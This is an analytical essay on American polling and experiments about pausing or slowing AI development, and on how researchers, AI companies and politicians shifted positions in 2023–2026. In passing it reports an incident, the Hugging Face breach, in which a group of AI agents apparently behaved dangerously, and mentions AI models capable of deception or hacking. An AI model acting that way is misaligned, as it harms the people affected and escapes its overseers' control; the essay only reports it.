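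The same survey shows how much a prompt can affect people's answers. Early on, YouGov asked how concerned people were about the end of the human race from any cause, and 43% were at least somewhat concerned. When it later named particular causes, 46% were concerned about AI and 66% about nuclear weapons. These higher figures are odd, because the first question covered every cause. YouGov attributes them to people being more likely to say they are concerned when a specific cause is mentioned.

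Rethink Priorities (2023), a research group, asked about a pause in the same month and found 51% in favour and 25% against. It told respondents that "some" technology leaders had signed the letter, instead of more than 1,000, and that others disagreed. It thought this more neutral wording might explain the lower support. It also offered a neutral answer, but this probably made little difference, since 24% took no side, compared with about 20% for YouGov's version that mentioned the critics. The two groups also recruited people from different websites, so some of the gap may be unrelated to the question.

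Rethink Priorities warned that on such an unfamiliar subject, some answers might be "pseudo-opinions", which people make up on the spot because they were asked. This fits Zaller's view that people answer from whatever comes to mind.

### Forced choices and trade-offs

A politician who votes for a pause is also rejecting the alternatives, so it helps to know what people would give up for one. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a June 2026 survey in which the AI Policy Institute had 1,007 likely voters choose between pairs of policies.

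| Choice | First option | Second option | Not sure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mandatory safety standards or no regulation | 78% | 8% | 14% |
| Mandatory safety standards or a ban | 66% | 21% | 13% |
| A ban or no regulation | 63% | 17% | 20% |

The institute's charts label the second policy an "outright ban", but the question described a temporary ban on systems more powerful than today's until research proved them safe, which is closer to a pause. Support for it was 63% when the alternative was no regulation and 21% when the alternative was standards. At least 42% of voters therefore prefer the ban to no regulation but would not choose it over standards.

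The AI Policy Institute has an interest in the result. According to its *Battleground Voters Want AI Guardrails*, the institute educates the public about the "urgent need" for oversight of AI, and a sister organisation campaigns for such policies. Its description of standards included preventing the use of AI to make bioweapons, which few people would vote against. The option without regulation left users responsible for anything illegal they did with AI. More neutral wording would probably have produced a smaller margin than 78% to 8%. The institute also had a reason to want standards to beat the ban, since it presents standards as the sensible middle position.

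The questions about data centres are harder to dismiss, because the institute described the ban in the same words both times. When the alternative was a local data centre with no AI rules, 57% chose the ban, compared with 38% when the data centre came with safety rules and protections for workers. In September, Quinnipiac asked only whether people would support or oppose an AI data centre in their community, and 72% were opposed. Many opponents of data centres may accept one on certain conditions.

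In the same survey, 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show they control it, but only 21% preferred the similar temporary ban to standards. The proposals differ somewhat, because the ban would also cover AI that is more powerful than today's but not smarter than humans. People could also agree with the statement without rejecting an alternative, and many may have thought that standards would achieve the same thing.

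These results complicate the dispute between Leicht and Krueger over whether to campaign for a pause early. A pause may be popular if Congress is choosing between a pause and no rules. If a credible bill on safety standards appears, most of that support could move to it, even if nobody has become less worried about AI. In Wlezien's thermostat model, demand for more rules falls after a law passes, but support for a pause might fall as soon as someone proposes a milder law.

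Pollsters seldom mention the downsides of restricting AI. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 86% supported independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 9% were opposed. But many people already want AI to slow down, and for them this is a minor drawback at most. Asking about higher prices or smaller pensions would be a harder test of support.

Opponents of a pause often cite rivalry with China. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports that about eight in ten voters told Fox News they favored careful development to manage the risks, while two in ten favored rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. But "careful" does not necessarily mean slow. A month later, only 59% told Fox News that the use of AI was moving too quickly.

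When people rate goals separately, their answers do not show which goal they would sacrifice for another. AP-NORC asked adults how important various goals should be in the government's approach to AI, without making them rank the goals. About eight in ten said keeping AI under human control should be a high priority. Democrats and Republicans gave similar answers about that goal and about promoting innovation, and Labow notes that they differed more over competition with other countries.

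### Polls on bans and on the Sanders–Casar bill

The Future of Life Institute commissioned a poll of 2,000 adults in autumn 2025. Its summary, *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), reports that 64% thought superhuman AI should not be developed until proven safe, or should never be developed. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* reports the two opinions separately, with 30% saying never and 34% saying only after confirmation that it could be controlled and made safe.

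The institute released the poll alongside its own call to prohibit superintelligence. In the announcement, which Hardin quotes, executive director Anthony Aguirre cited the poll and said that the institute had asked humanity whether it approved of AI developers' work, which the developers had not done.

Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), the full report from the firm that ran the poll, shows how much respondents read before giving an overall opinion. One description told them that many researchers thought superhuman AI could follow expert-level AI within months or even weeks. It also said that supporters expected enormous benefits and critics warned of extreme risks. Respondents then judged lists of benefits and risks, so they had already thought about the subject more than most voters ever do. Their answers may be better informed, but they are a poor guide to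 what the public ordinarily thinks.

Some respondents may have misunderstood the questions. When asked about the potential extinction of humanity, 66% of American respondents called it a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, and 23% called it a bad reason. Many of the 23% seem more likely to have meant that extinction would be bad than that it is a poor argument against the technology.

The poll also found 73% support for slow, heavily regulated development and 64% support for an immediate pause until AI is proven safe, so at least 37% supported both (73 + 64 − 100). These answers can be consistent, since a person could want a pause first and regulated development later. But advocates of a pause and advocates of regulation could both count these people as supporters.

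In September 2026, Data for Progress, a progressive think tank and polling firm, asked more than 1,300 likely voters about the Sanders–Casar bill. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, reported that 68% supported it, including 63% of Republicans, and 25% opposed it. The report does not include the exact question or name any funder of the poll. Data for Progress shares the sponsors' politics, so it has some interest in showing that their bill is popular.

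Someone who wanted only the bill's pause, or only its ban, had to accept or reject both. The 63% figure for Republicans is especially hard to interpret as firm support for both, because only 41% of Republicans told CBS in the same month that companies should stop or slow down.

The results for stopping development make more sense alongside the other options in each poll.

| Poll | Form of stopping | Alternatives | Support |
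| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CBS News/YouGov, September 2026 | Stop AI development | Slow down, keep the pace or speed up | 12% |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Bar more powerful systems until research proves them safe | Mandatory safety standards | 21% |
| Quinnipiac University, September 2026 | Stop developing powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated | Slow down, keep the pace or move faster | 30% |
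| Future of Life Institute, autumn 2025 | Never develop superhuman AI | Develop it once it is safe, or sooner | 30% |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Bar more powerful systems until research proves them safe | No regulation | 63% |
| Future of Life Institute, autumn 2025 | Pause advanced AI immediately until it is proven safe | None named | 64% |
| Data for Progress, September 2026 | Pause advanced AI and permanently ban superintelligence | None named | 68% |

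Support for stopping AI development is 30% or less when people can choose a milder restriction, and more than 60% when they can't. The polls differ in other ways too, but the AI Policy Institute's two results come from the same survey. Most Americans seem to want more restriction than they have now, and to accept a stop if it is the only restriction offered. Perhaps a fifth to a third prefer a stop to milder measures.

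### How much voters care

Even a firm opinion may have little effect on a vote. In its April 2023 poll, Rethink Priorities estimated that 72% of people worried only a little or not at all about AI's negative effects in their daily lives, and that fewer than 10% worried a lot.

Three years later, the magazine The Argument compared voters' fear of AI with their political priorities in a survey of 3,008 registered voters, conducted from 29 May to 3 June 2026. According to The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026), 27% thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct, but only 6% listed AI among their two most important issues. Since 25% thought extinction likely and did not list AI, only about 2% did both. Most of the people who listed AI must therefore have had other reasons, perhaps jobs or data centres.

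"Don't care" is a harsh description of the 25%. People may leave extinction off their list because they think it is far away, doubt that any politician can prevent it, or have more immediate worries, such as this month's rent. But the reason makes little difference to a legislator who is deciding what to work on. Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) reports that in April 2026 only 6% of senior congressional staffers expected AI or data centres to be among voters' three most important issues in the midterms, while 93% named inflation and the cost of living.

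EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) reports that by October, after the summer's incidents, 35% of adults told AP-NORC that AI was one of the most important issues in their vote. This isn't directly comparable with the 6% in The Argument's poll, because The Argument's respondents could choose only two issues, while AP-NORC's could choose many. The economy got 85%, the cost of living 84%, health care 69% and the war with Iran 64%. Together with AI, these add up to 337%, so the average person named more than three of these five issues.

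The October poll does show that AI was much less important to voters than household costs. Other surveys from the campaign had similar results. *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) reports that the economy, health care and the Iran war led voters' priorities in Gallup's October survey. In that survey, 30% called the construction of data centres extremely important to their vote for Congress, compared with 47% for Iran.

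On election day, voters had to name the single most important issue facing the country. PBS News' *The economy and the state of democracy are voters’ top issues* (2026) reports that about four in ten chose the economy and three in ten chose the state of democracy. About three in ten chose any other issue, including health care, immigration, the war and AI.

Voters who care about AI may not know which party to support. AP-NORC found in September that 23% trusted the Democrats more to handle AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% thought neither party could do a good job. An issue can gain importance without helping either party, which gives both less reason to act on it.

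Salience can also change faster than support. Lakshya Jain, who directs political data at The Argument, compares AI with abortion. Before the Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to abortion in 2022, polls showed that ending it would be unpopular, but not how badly it would hurt Republicans. Jain expects something similar if people start to experience the harms of AI themselves. His colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs worries that it will take a crisis to make voters care.

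## Experiments on what warnings do to opinion

Surveys cannot separate the effect of the 2023 warnings from that of ChatGPT, but randomised experiments can isolate what a warning does.

### Whether warnings about extinction distract from present harms

When company heads and scientists warned in 2023 of extinction from AI, critics objected that the warnings would distract people from harm AI was already doing, such as spreading misinformation and making biased decisions. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the objection in three online experiments between February and June 2024. They recruited 3,000 Americans for the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons for the second, and 4,800 Americans for the third.

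One group read five news headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity's survival. A second group read about AI's present harms, a third read about its benefits, and a control group read no headlines. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that only the content would differ.

The extinction headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. A rise of 0.28 is equivalent to 28 in every 100 people moving up one point and the rest staying put. On a ten-point scale the rise was 0.31, which was no longer statistically significant after a correction for the number of tests. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, so without the correction a few would probably have looked true by chance.

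Concern about present harms did not fall consistently. In the second experiment, people who read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which is the best evidence for the critics. In the larger third experiment, the equivalent group rated it 0.11 points higher, a difference that could easily be chance. People in every group thought present harms were more likely than existential ones.

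*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people see AI, accepts that this is evidence against distraction in individuals, but notes that institutions could still be distracted. It is harder for a committee to write two bills in one session than for a person to worry about two things at once.

The experiments provide less evidence about support for restriction. Hoes and Gilardi also asked some participants about AI policies and a petition, but the main text of their article covers only beliefs about what AI could do.

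### From worry to support for rules

In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) measured demand for policy directly. In October and early November 2024, 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy read a pessimistic statement by an invented politician, an optimistic one, or nothing. The pessimistic statement warned that AI and automation would reduce jobs and worsen working conditions, and promised to protect workers. Among people who read nothing, 64% wanted politicians to intervene. The pessimistic statement raised that share by 6.7 percentage points, and the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6 points.

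But the extra demand was vague. The researchers offered nine policies, including minimum wages, a tax on firms that use robots, and stronger regulation of AI and social media. Readers of the pessimistic statement were slightly more likely than the control group to choose regulation, but so were readers of the optimistic one. None of the policies was a pause in AI development, so the experiment can't show whether fear for jobs makes people want one.

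Warnings seem to change beliefs about AI more than support for rules. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, had some of their 2,142 American participants read that AI uses enormous amounts of energy. Reading this lowered participants' rating of AI's effect on the environment by 29.4 points on a scale from −100 to 100, and raised their support for stricter environmental regulation of AI companies by 5.4 points on a scale of the same length. Support was already fairly high in the control group, at 42, which may have left less room for a warning to raise it.

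In May 2024, researchers had 877 Americans read a roughly 400-word mock news article on AI's dangers to jobs, health care, safety and education. On a seven-point scale, these readers supported further AI development 0.67 points less than a control group, but rated federal regulation only 0.21 points more important. They also agreed 0.31 points more strongly that scientists should understand all the problems that might arise before releasing more AI, which is probably the closest of these measures to a conditional pause.

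Shorter warnings change opinion less. In *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, a 2021 research note, 55% of people who read one sentence saying that AI "could spell the end of humanity" favoured developing it, compared with 58% of those who didn't read the sentence.

Researchers often report effects in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's answers are spread. Suppose that opinions on AI rules follow a bell curve and that everyone above a certain point on it supports a rule. If 50% support the rule at first, moving the whole curve up by 0.2 standard deviations raises support to 58%. If 80% support it at first, the same shift raises support only to 85%, because fewer people are close to the dividing point. Battiston and colleagues found a rise from 64% to about 71%, which is also a shift of roughly 0.2 standard deviations. An effect this size could decide a close referendum, but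 most people would stay on the side they started on.

Campaigners may be more interested in which warning works best. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested campaign messages and found that jobs did better than extinction, but it could not settle this question because it did not measure persuasion. Each participant saw four of 18 messages at a time and picked the ones most and least likely to make them act. People can pick a message that hasn't changed their minds, and the study had no control group to show whether it had. In the study's focus groups, participants cared about jobs but often saw retraining as their own responsibility and not as a political matter, which is another reason for caution about jobs messages.

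### Experts, incidents and party leaders

Expert warnings are less persuasive than one might expect. In AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, an informal poll, people estimated the chance that advanced AI would cause extinction or leave humanity largely powerless, read an argument, and then estimated it again. The average estimate rose by about 1.3 percentage points across the arguments for AI risk. The argument from expert opinion was the least persuasive, behind even a dummy argument that AI might contribute a lot to music.

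A commenter pointed out a likely reason. The argument said that experts gave extinction a substantial chance, "e.g. 5%", but participants' own estimates already averaged 24%. Someone who starts at 24% and learns that experts say 5% has good reason to worry less.

The kind of messenger may not matter much either. Brodeur and colleagues attributed some messages to a scientist and others to a journalist, and found almost no difference in the results. Expert messages can also increase support for AI, as messages about scientific agreement did in two experiments reported in *How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026). Advocates of a pause therefore can't assume that more expert statements would favour their side.

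A real incident may persuade people who are not persuaded by expert warnings. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups in which participants turned a dial to rate a script as they listened. In late July 2026, the script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, which liberals found fairly convincing and conservatives did not. In August, the firm replaced the warnings with the story of the Hugging Face breach. Most participants had not heard of it, many were horrified, and conservatives became more willing to believe that AI could be catastrophic.

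This was not a randomised experiment. The August groups met on different dates and heard a script that differed in other ways, such as including an admission that the danger sounded like science fiction. The effect on support for policy is also uncertain, because the July participants had already supported all six proposed rules, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. The breach may therefore have given people a new reason to support rules they already wanted.

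There is less evidence on party cues. In *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff surveyed 129 state legislators in 2021 and 2022 and studied several AI laws. They found that the two parties could often cooperate on AI at first, partly because neither had a settled position for its members to follow, but that cooperation later became harder. Most of the experiments on warnings took place before Trump and Sanders took opposite sides on a slowdown, so the same warning might now move Democrats more and Republicans less. Researchers could test this directly by telling some voters that Trump opposes a pause, others that Sanders supports one, and the rest neither.

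### Rival arguments and China

Outside an experiment, people who hear a warning about AI usually hear replies too. The poll by AI Impacts hints at how much those replies matter. In its first round, each argument came with counter-arguments, and 21 people lowered their estimate of the risk while only seven raised it. In the main round, which left out the counter-arguments, 20% raised their estimate and 15% lowered it. But the first round had only 40 participants, and people were not randomly assigned between the rounds.

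Battiston and colleagues provide a better comparison, because one of their randomly assigned statements combined the pessimistic and optimistic cases. This combined statement raised demand for intervention by 4.0 points, compared with 6.7 for the pessimistic statement alone. Adding the optimistic case therefore reduced the effect by about 40%, although the 2.7-point gap is small enough that the true reduction could be quite different.

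The most common reply to a proposed pause in AI development is that China would not stop. In a poll by America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling group, the share who wanted Americans to develop AI as quickly as possible rose by 14 points, but only to 33%, after respondents considered the threat of China becoming the world leader. The pollsters asked the same people twice, without a control group, so some may have changed their answers because the question seemed to invite it.

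An older randomised experiment suggests the opposite. In a 2018 survey described in the chapter *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe gave each American respondent one of several messages about the US and China. A message about national rivalry did little to change respondents' views, but one about the dangers of an arms race reduced their support for investing in military AI. Few people in 2018 thought of AI as a decisive military technology, so the rivalry message could well be more persuasive now.

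### How long the effects last

Most experiments on AI warnings ask for opinions within minutes of the warning, but Battiston and colleagues contacted 2,991 of their participants again about two months later. They found no difference between the groups in demand for intervention. With about 750 people in each group, the margin of error for the difference between two groups is about 5 points. This follow-up would probably have detected the original 6.7-point effect if it had lasted in full, but could have missed a remainder of two or three points.

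Persuasion on other subjects fades in a similar way. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared how well human experts and AI models persuade people in written conversations. The effects of both shrank substantially within months, and an effect on donations was no longer detectable at the follow-up.

Battiston and colleagues suggest that a statement's effect fades faster when it mainly reminds people of a subject than when it teaches them something new. If so, a report of an unfamiliar incident might affect opinion for longer than another general warning, but none of these experiments tested that.

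Participants in an experiment also pay more attention than ordinary readers. Battiston and colleagues required people to answer questions about the statement correctly before continuing, and 41% made at least one mistake first. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) gives an idea of how much attention matters. A single open conversation with an AI model moved people's views by 0.36 standard deviations, enough to raise support from 50% to 64%, but an AI assistant that tried to influence people for eight weeks without telling them had little effect. The subject was universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, and people may respond differently to warnings of danger.

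A change of opinion may also fail to produce action. In the survey by Battiston and colleagues, almost 43% said they would sign a petition about AI and automation, but only about 3% did so when given a link. The pessimistic statement did not make people noticeably more willing to sign. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI models try to persuade 14,779 people on various subjects, and measured real petition signatures and donations as well as opinions. They found no correlation between persuasion's effects on attitudes and its effects on behaviour. A warning that increases support in a poll may therefore be a poor way to get people to join a protest.

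### Repeated warnings and false alarms

If the effect of one warning fades, campaigners can issue another. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each warning raises support for a pause by 6 points, that half of any gain disappears each month, and that campaigners issue a new warning every month. Support would build up towards 12 points above its starting level. But if warning fatigue made each warning 20% less effective than the one before, support would peak in the second month and then decline.

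| Month | Gain in support without fatigue | Gain in support with fatigue |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 2 | 9.0 | 7.8 |
| 3 | 10.5 | 7.7 |
| 4 | 11.3 | 6.9 |
| 5 | 11.6 | 5.9 |
| 6 | 11.8 | 4.9 |

None of the AI experiments above gave people a series of warnings, so they can't show which column is more realistic. The best evidence comes from studies of whether false alarms about weather make people ignore the next warning.

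LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making*, tested in a laboratory how false alarms affect decisions. Participants decided each night whether to pay to salt a town's roads, and faced a large penalty if unsalted roads froze. A computer advised them, and the researchers varied how often it recommended salt when no freeze followed. Very high rates of false alarms led to worse decisions, but reducing the rate slightly made no significant difference. Participants followed the advice more often, and decided better, when the forecast also gave the probability of freezing.

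Field studies disagree. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) analysed American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 and found that they killed more people in areas where a larger share of earlier warnings had been false. A one-standard-deviation increase in that share was associated with 12% to 29% more deaths, after adjusting for other differences between tornadoes. *False Alarms and Missed Events* (Ripberger and colleagues, 2015) found a plausible mechanism in a regional survey. People who thought the warnings were inaccurate trusted the National Weather Service less, and people who trusted it less were less likely to say they would take shelter.

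Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, surveyed 4,162 people in the southeastern United States and found that a county's actual false alarm rate did not predict whether residents took protective action. Residents thought the warnings were more accurate than they were, and false alarms that people don't notice or remember can't reduce their trust in forecasters. Dow and Cutter (1998), in *Crying Wolf*, studied people in the Carolinas who faced two hurricanes in one summer and found that evacuating unnecessarily for the first had little influence on their decisions about the second.

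The studies may disagree partly because some measure deaths, which depend on what people did, while others use surveys, which depend on what people remember or intend. None of the field studies assigned false alarms at random, so places with many false alarms may also differ from other places in housing or in how hard tornadoes are to see. On balance, false alarms can reduce trust, but a few probably do not make most people stop listening to warnings.

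AI warnings are frequent, like weather warnings, but vaguer about timing. A tornado warning covers a small area for less than an hour, so by evening everyone there can know whether a tornado came. A warning that superintelligence could one day kill everyone has no set date when people can check it, so it cannot clearly fail. That may protect the people who gave it from an obvious loss of trust, but unlike weather forecasters, they cannot point to a long record of accurate warnings. People may get bored, as in Downs's theory, without deciding that the experts were wrong.

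If an expert predicts that AI will cause mass unemployment by a certain year and most people still have jobs then, critics will remember. The laboratory study suggests giving a probability instead, because a 5% chance of disaster is compatible with a year in which none occurs. But in the AI Impacts poll, the argument that mentioned a 5% chance was the least persuasive. Warnings that protect experts' long-term credibility may therefore alarm fewer people when they are issued.

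## How the positions of researchers, companies and politicians have moved

Many of the people who warn about AI ask for more now than they did in 2023, but news reports often confuse two requests. Some people want companies to pause now. Others ask only for the means to pause later, such as a way for inspectors to check that every company has stopped. Counting both groups as supporters of a pause overstates support for pausing now.

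### Four public statements

The best-known statements since 2023 differ in what they ask for and in who signed them.

| Statement | Demand | Asks anyone to stop? | Company leaders who signed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pause letter, March 2023 | At least six months without training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | Yes | Elon Musk, who announced his own AI company that July, but not the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic |
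| Extinction statement, May 2023 | Make reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority | No | The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic |
| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | Prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and the public strongly backs it | Yes, but only work on superintelligence | None of those three |
| "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 | US support for an international effort to develop ways of pacing automated AI development | No | The head of Anthropic and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta |

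Leaders of the top AI companies signed the statements that did not ask them to stop anything. According to techyes' *Top AI researchers and CEOs warn against ‘risk of extinction’*, the drafters kept the extinction statement to 22 words so that signatories would have little to disagree about. A series of such statements is a poor substitute for a repeated survey because the wording and the people invited to sign change each time.

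Comparing statements that asked for similar things is fairer, and it shows that demands became stronger, though less dramatically than a jump from "global priority" to "prohibition" suggests. The pause letter and the later superintelligence statement both asked for a stop. The superintelligence statement set no end date, but it covered only a kind of AI that nobody had yet built, so companies could have obeyed it for a while without changing much. Neither the extinction statement nor the later "Pacing the Frontier" asked anyone to stop, but the extinction statement only named a priority, while "Pacing the Frontier" asked a particular government to start a particular piece of work.

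Economists made a similar request for preparation two weeks before "Pacing the Frontier". Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026) announced a statement, signed by sixteen Nobel laureates, warning that AI could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and much faster. The signatories wanted policymakers and technology leaders to prepare for this change. Their concern was the economy, so their signatures don't show that they support a pause.

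### What AI researchers think

People choose whether to sign a statement, so signatures cannot show what a typical researcher thinks. Surveys are better for this. In autumn 2023, AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Depending on the wording of the question, between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance that advanced AI would lead to human extinction or something similarly bad.

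AI Impacts also asked researchers which rate of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. About 35% chose a slower rate, 27% the current one and 38% a faster one. Many researchers therefore saw a serious risk of catastrophe and did not want to slow down. They may have thought the benefits were worth the risk, or that slowing down would not make AI safer.

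Pew Research Center surveyed AI experts and American adults in 2024. Only 15% of the experts were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 51% of the public. But 56% of the experts and 58% of the public worried that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI. This is further evidence that concern about AI is a poor proxy for support for regulating it.

Only about 15% of the researchers AI Impacts contacted answered its survey, and people who think a lot about AI risk may have been more willing to take part. Both surveys took place well before the incidents of 2026, which many researchers found more alarming than the public did.

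### Companies in the summer of 2026

On 3 June 2026, OpenAI published a report arguing that democratic governments, rather than companies acting alone, must ultimately set the rules for AI. The next day, according to Axios, Anthropic became the first leading developer to explicitly ask for a way to coordinate a worldwide pause. Anthropic promised to help build the systems for a credible slowdown or pause, but did not say what it would do, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* pointed out that the vast computing infrastructure behind frontier AI would make a slowdown hard to monitor or enforce.

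"Pacing the Frontier" followed on 28 July. A copy of the list saved that day had 1,134 signatories, of whom 533 worked at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google and 62 at Meta (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*). Willison later gave the total as 1,324, so about 86% had signed by the end of the first day. The organisers had probably gathered most of the signatures privately before publishing the list.

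Of the first 1,134 signatories, 267 (almost a quarter) withheld their names. They apparently saw some risk in being identified, even though the request was mild and both OpenAI and Anthropic soon endorsed it. This fits Kuran's idea that people hide opinions that could get them fired. It also suggests that fewer employees at the companies would have signed a stronger statement than agreed with it.

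A small minority of employees signed the statement. thezvi quotes estimates that 9.8% of Anthropic's staff had signed, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. These estimates are rough because the staff numbers come from LinkedIn. The views of the other employees are unclear, since they may have disagreed, been afraid to sign or never heard of the statement. Senior people were much more likely to sign than employees overall. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive and several of its co-founders, OpenAI's chief scientist and chief research officer, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer.

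The statement's signatories asked only for "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI research, in which AI does the work of building better AI. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan that many signatories he had spoken to did not want a pause.

The signatories endorsed only the ability to slow AI development, and they disagreed about what should follow. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, hoped companies would voluntarily design the mechanisms for slowing down before the government stepped in, according to The Decoder. One OpenAI employee promised to fight a permanent pause. Another, Micah Carroll, thought the world might urgently want an internationally coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban in the near future.

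Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that considers superintelligence likely to kill everyone, thought the statement hid too much by saying that society might need time to address "emerging risks". He objected that readers would think of AI models hacking companies, while some signatories meant machines replacing humanity. thezvi, who quotes the criticism, replied that the ambiguity was deliberate and worth the extra signatures. But if Congress later proposes a costly slowdown, people who signed because they were worried about hacking may not support it.

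### Amodei's call for a slowdown

In early September, Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned and said that people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (Trent, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, agreed with him and put the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years above 10%. Both had signed the July statement.

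Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September. He had asked in July for the means to slow down, and now wrote that companies must actually slow the rate at which they improve their models. He gave two reasons. AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors, and the Hugging Face breach had shown how a group of AI agents could behave. He proposed three steps:

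1. Each company would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, so they could check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with help from their governments.
3. Democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

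Anthropic committed itself only to the first step. Amodei wrote in November that the company had since begun working with embedded evaluators. Evaluators can make a future slowdown verifiable, but they do not slow development by themselves. Anthropic therefore changed what it advocated more than what it promised to do.

Amodei still thinks that a pause "made little sense" in 2023. Models then could not act coherently as agents or carry out serious deception, so he compares studying their risks to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He argues that researchers could learn a great deal from today's models, and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger.

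This explanation is plausible for technical research but less so for politics. The pause proposed in the March 2023 letter was also meant to give governments time to develop ways of overseeing AI, which did not require a more capable model. In July 2026 Amodei signed a statement saying that the world still lacked the tools to pace AI development. Starting work on oversight earlier might have helped, even if the pause would have taught researchers little.

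Altman and Musk supported the essay within hours. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) also lists Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft as supporters. According to *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026), Altman told employees that OpenAI was considering slowing down, and the company had already delayed its Astra model to improve its safeguards. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells the chips that most AI runs on, continued to call the risks overblown.

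### Whether a company could slow down alone

David Sacks, a technology adviser to Trump, told Amodei and Altman to slow down if their unreleased models were frightening enough, and to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission" (NPR, *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown*, 2026).

Companies usually reply that a developer who slows down alone will lose to one who doesn't. Axios compares their position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by acting selfishly but both would do better by cooperating. Suppose a company has one rival and ranks the possible outcomes for itself from 1 (worst) to 4 (best).

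| | The rival slows down | The rival races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The company slows down | 3 | 1 |
| The company races | 4 | 2 |

The company does better by racing whether its rival slows down (4 rather than 3) or races (2 rather than 1). The same is true for the rival, so both race and get 2, although both would get 3 if they slowed down together. Suppose inspectors can detect racing and a regulator imposes a penalty of 2 points. Racing then gives a company 2 if its rival slows down and 0 if its rival races, compared with 3 and 1 for slowing down, so both companies slow down. The July statement's request for technical and governance tools was in effect a request for such inspectors and penalties.

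The numbers are invented, and Sacks's objection is a good reason to question them. A company that expected its next model to cause a catastrophe should not want to build it, whatever its rivals did. The dilemma applies better when the danger comes from the whole industry going too fast, because one company's restraint would then do little to prevent it.

Companies can also manage short stops. Altman said the Hugging Face breach forced OpenAI to pause its own model training, Axios reported. A longer stop would be harder. *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (CA23, 2026) estimates that Anthropic's lead will probably be less than a month when it most needs the time. If that is right, Anthropic could stop for a few weeks without falling behind, but not for the year or two that Amodei wants.

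Competitors who agree to restrict their output may break antitrust law, so AI companies face a legal risk if they slow down together. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's company under the main US antitrust statute. The plaintiffs cited as evidence Amodei's statement that coordinating on pace would need an antitrust waiver and Altman's that OpenAI would not wait for one. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption "a ruse" and propose other ways to structure talks on safety. Only a government can remove this legal risk with certainty, so the companies need its permission to slow down together, though not to slow down alone.

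### The federal government

Federal rules on AI development loosened over the same period. In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers of the most powerful models to share their safety test results with the government. Trump revoked the order in January 2025. In June 2026 he signed an order that let companies decide whether the government should review their new models, Garekar writes.

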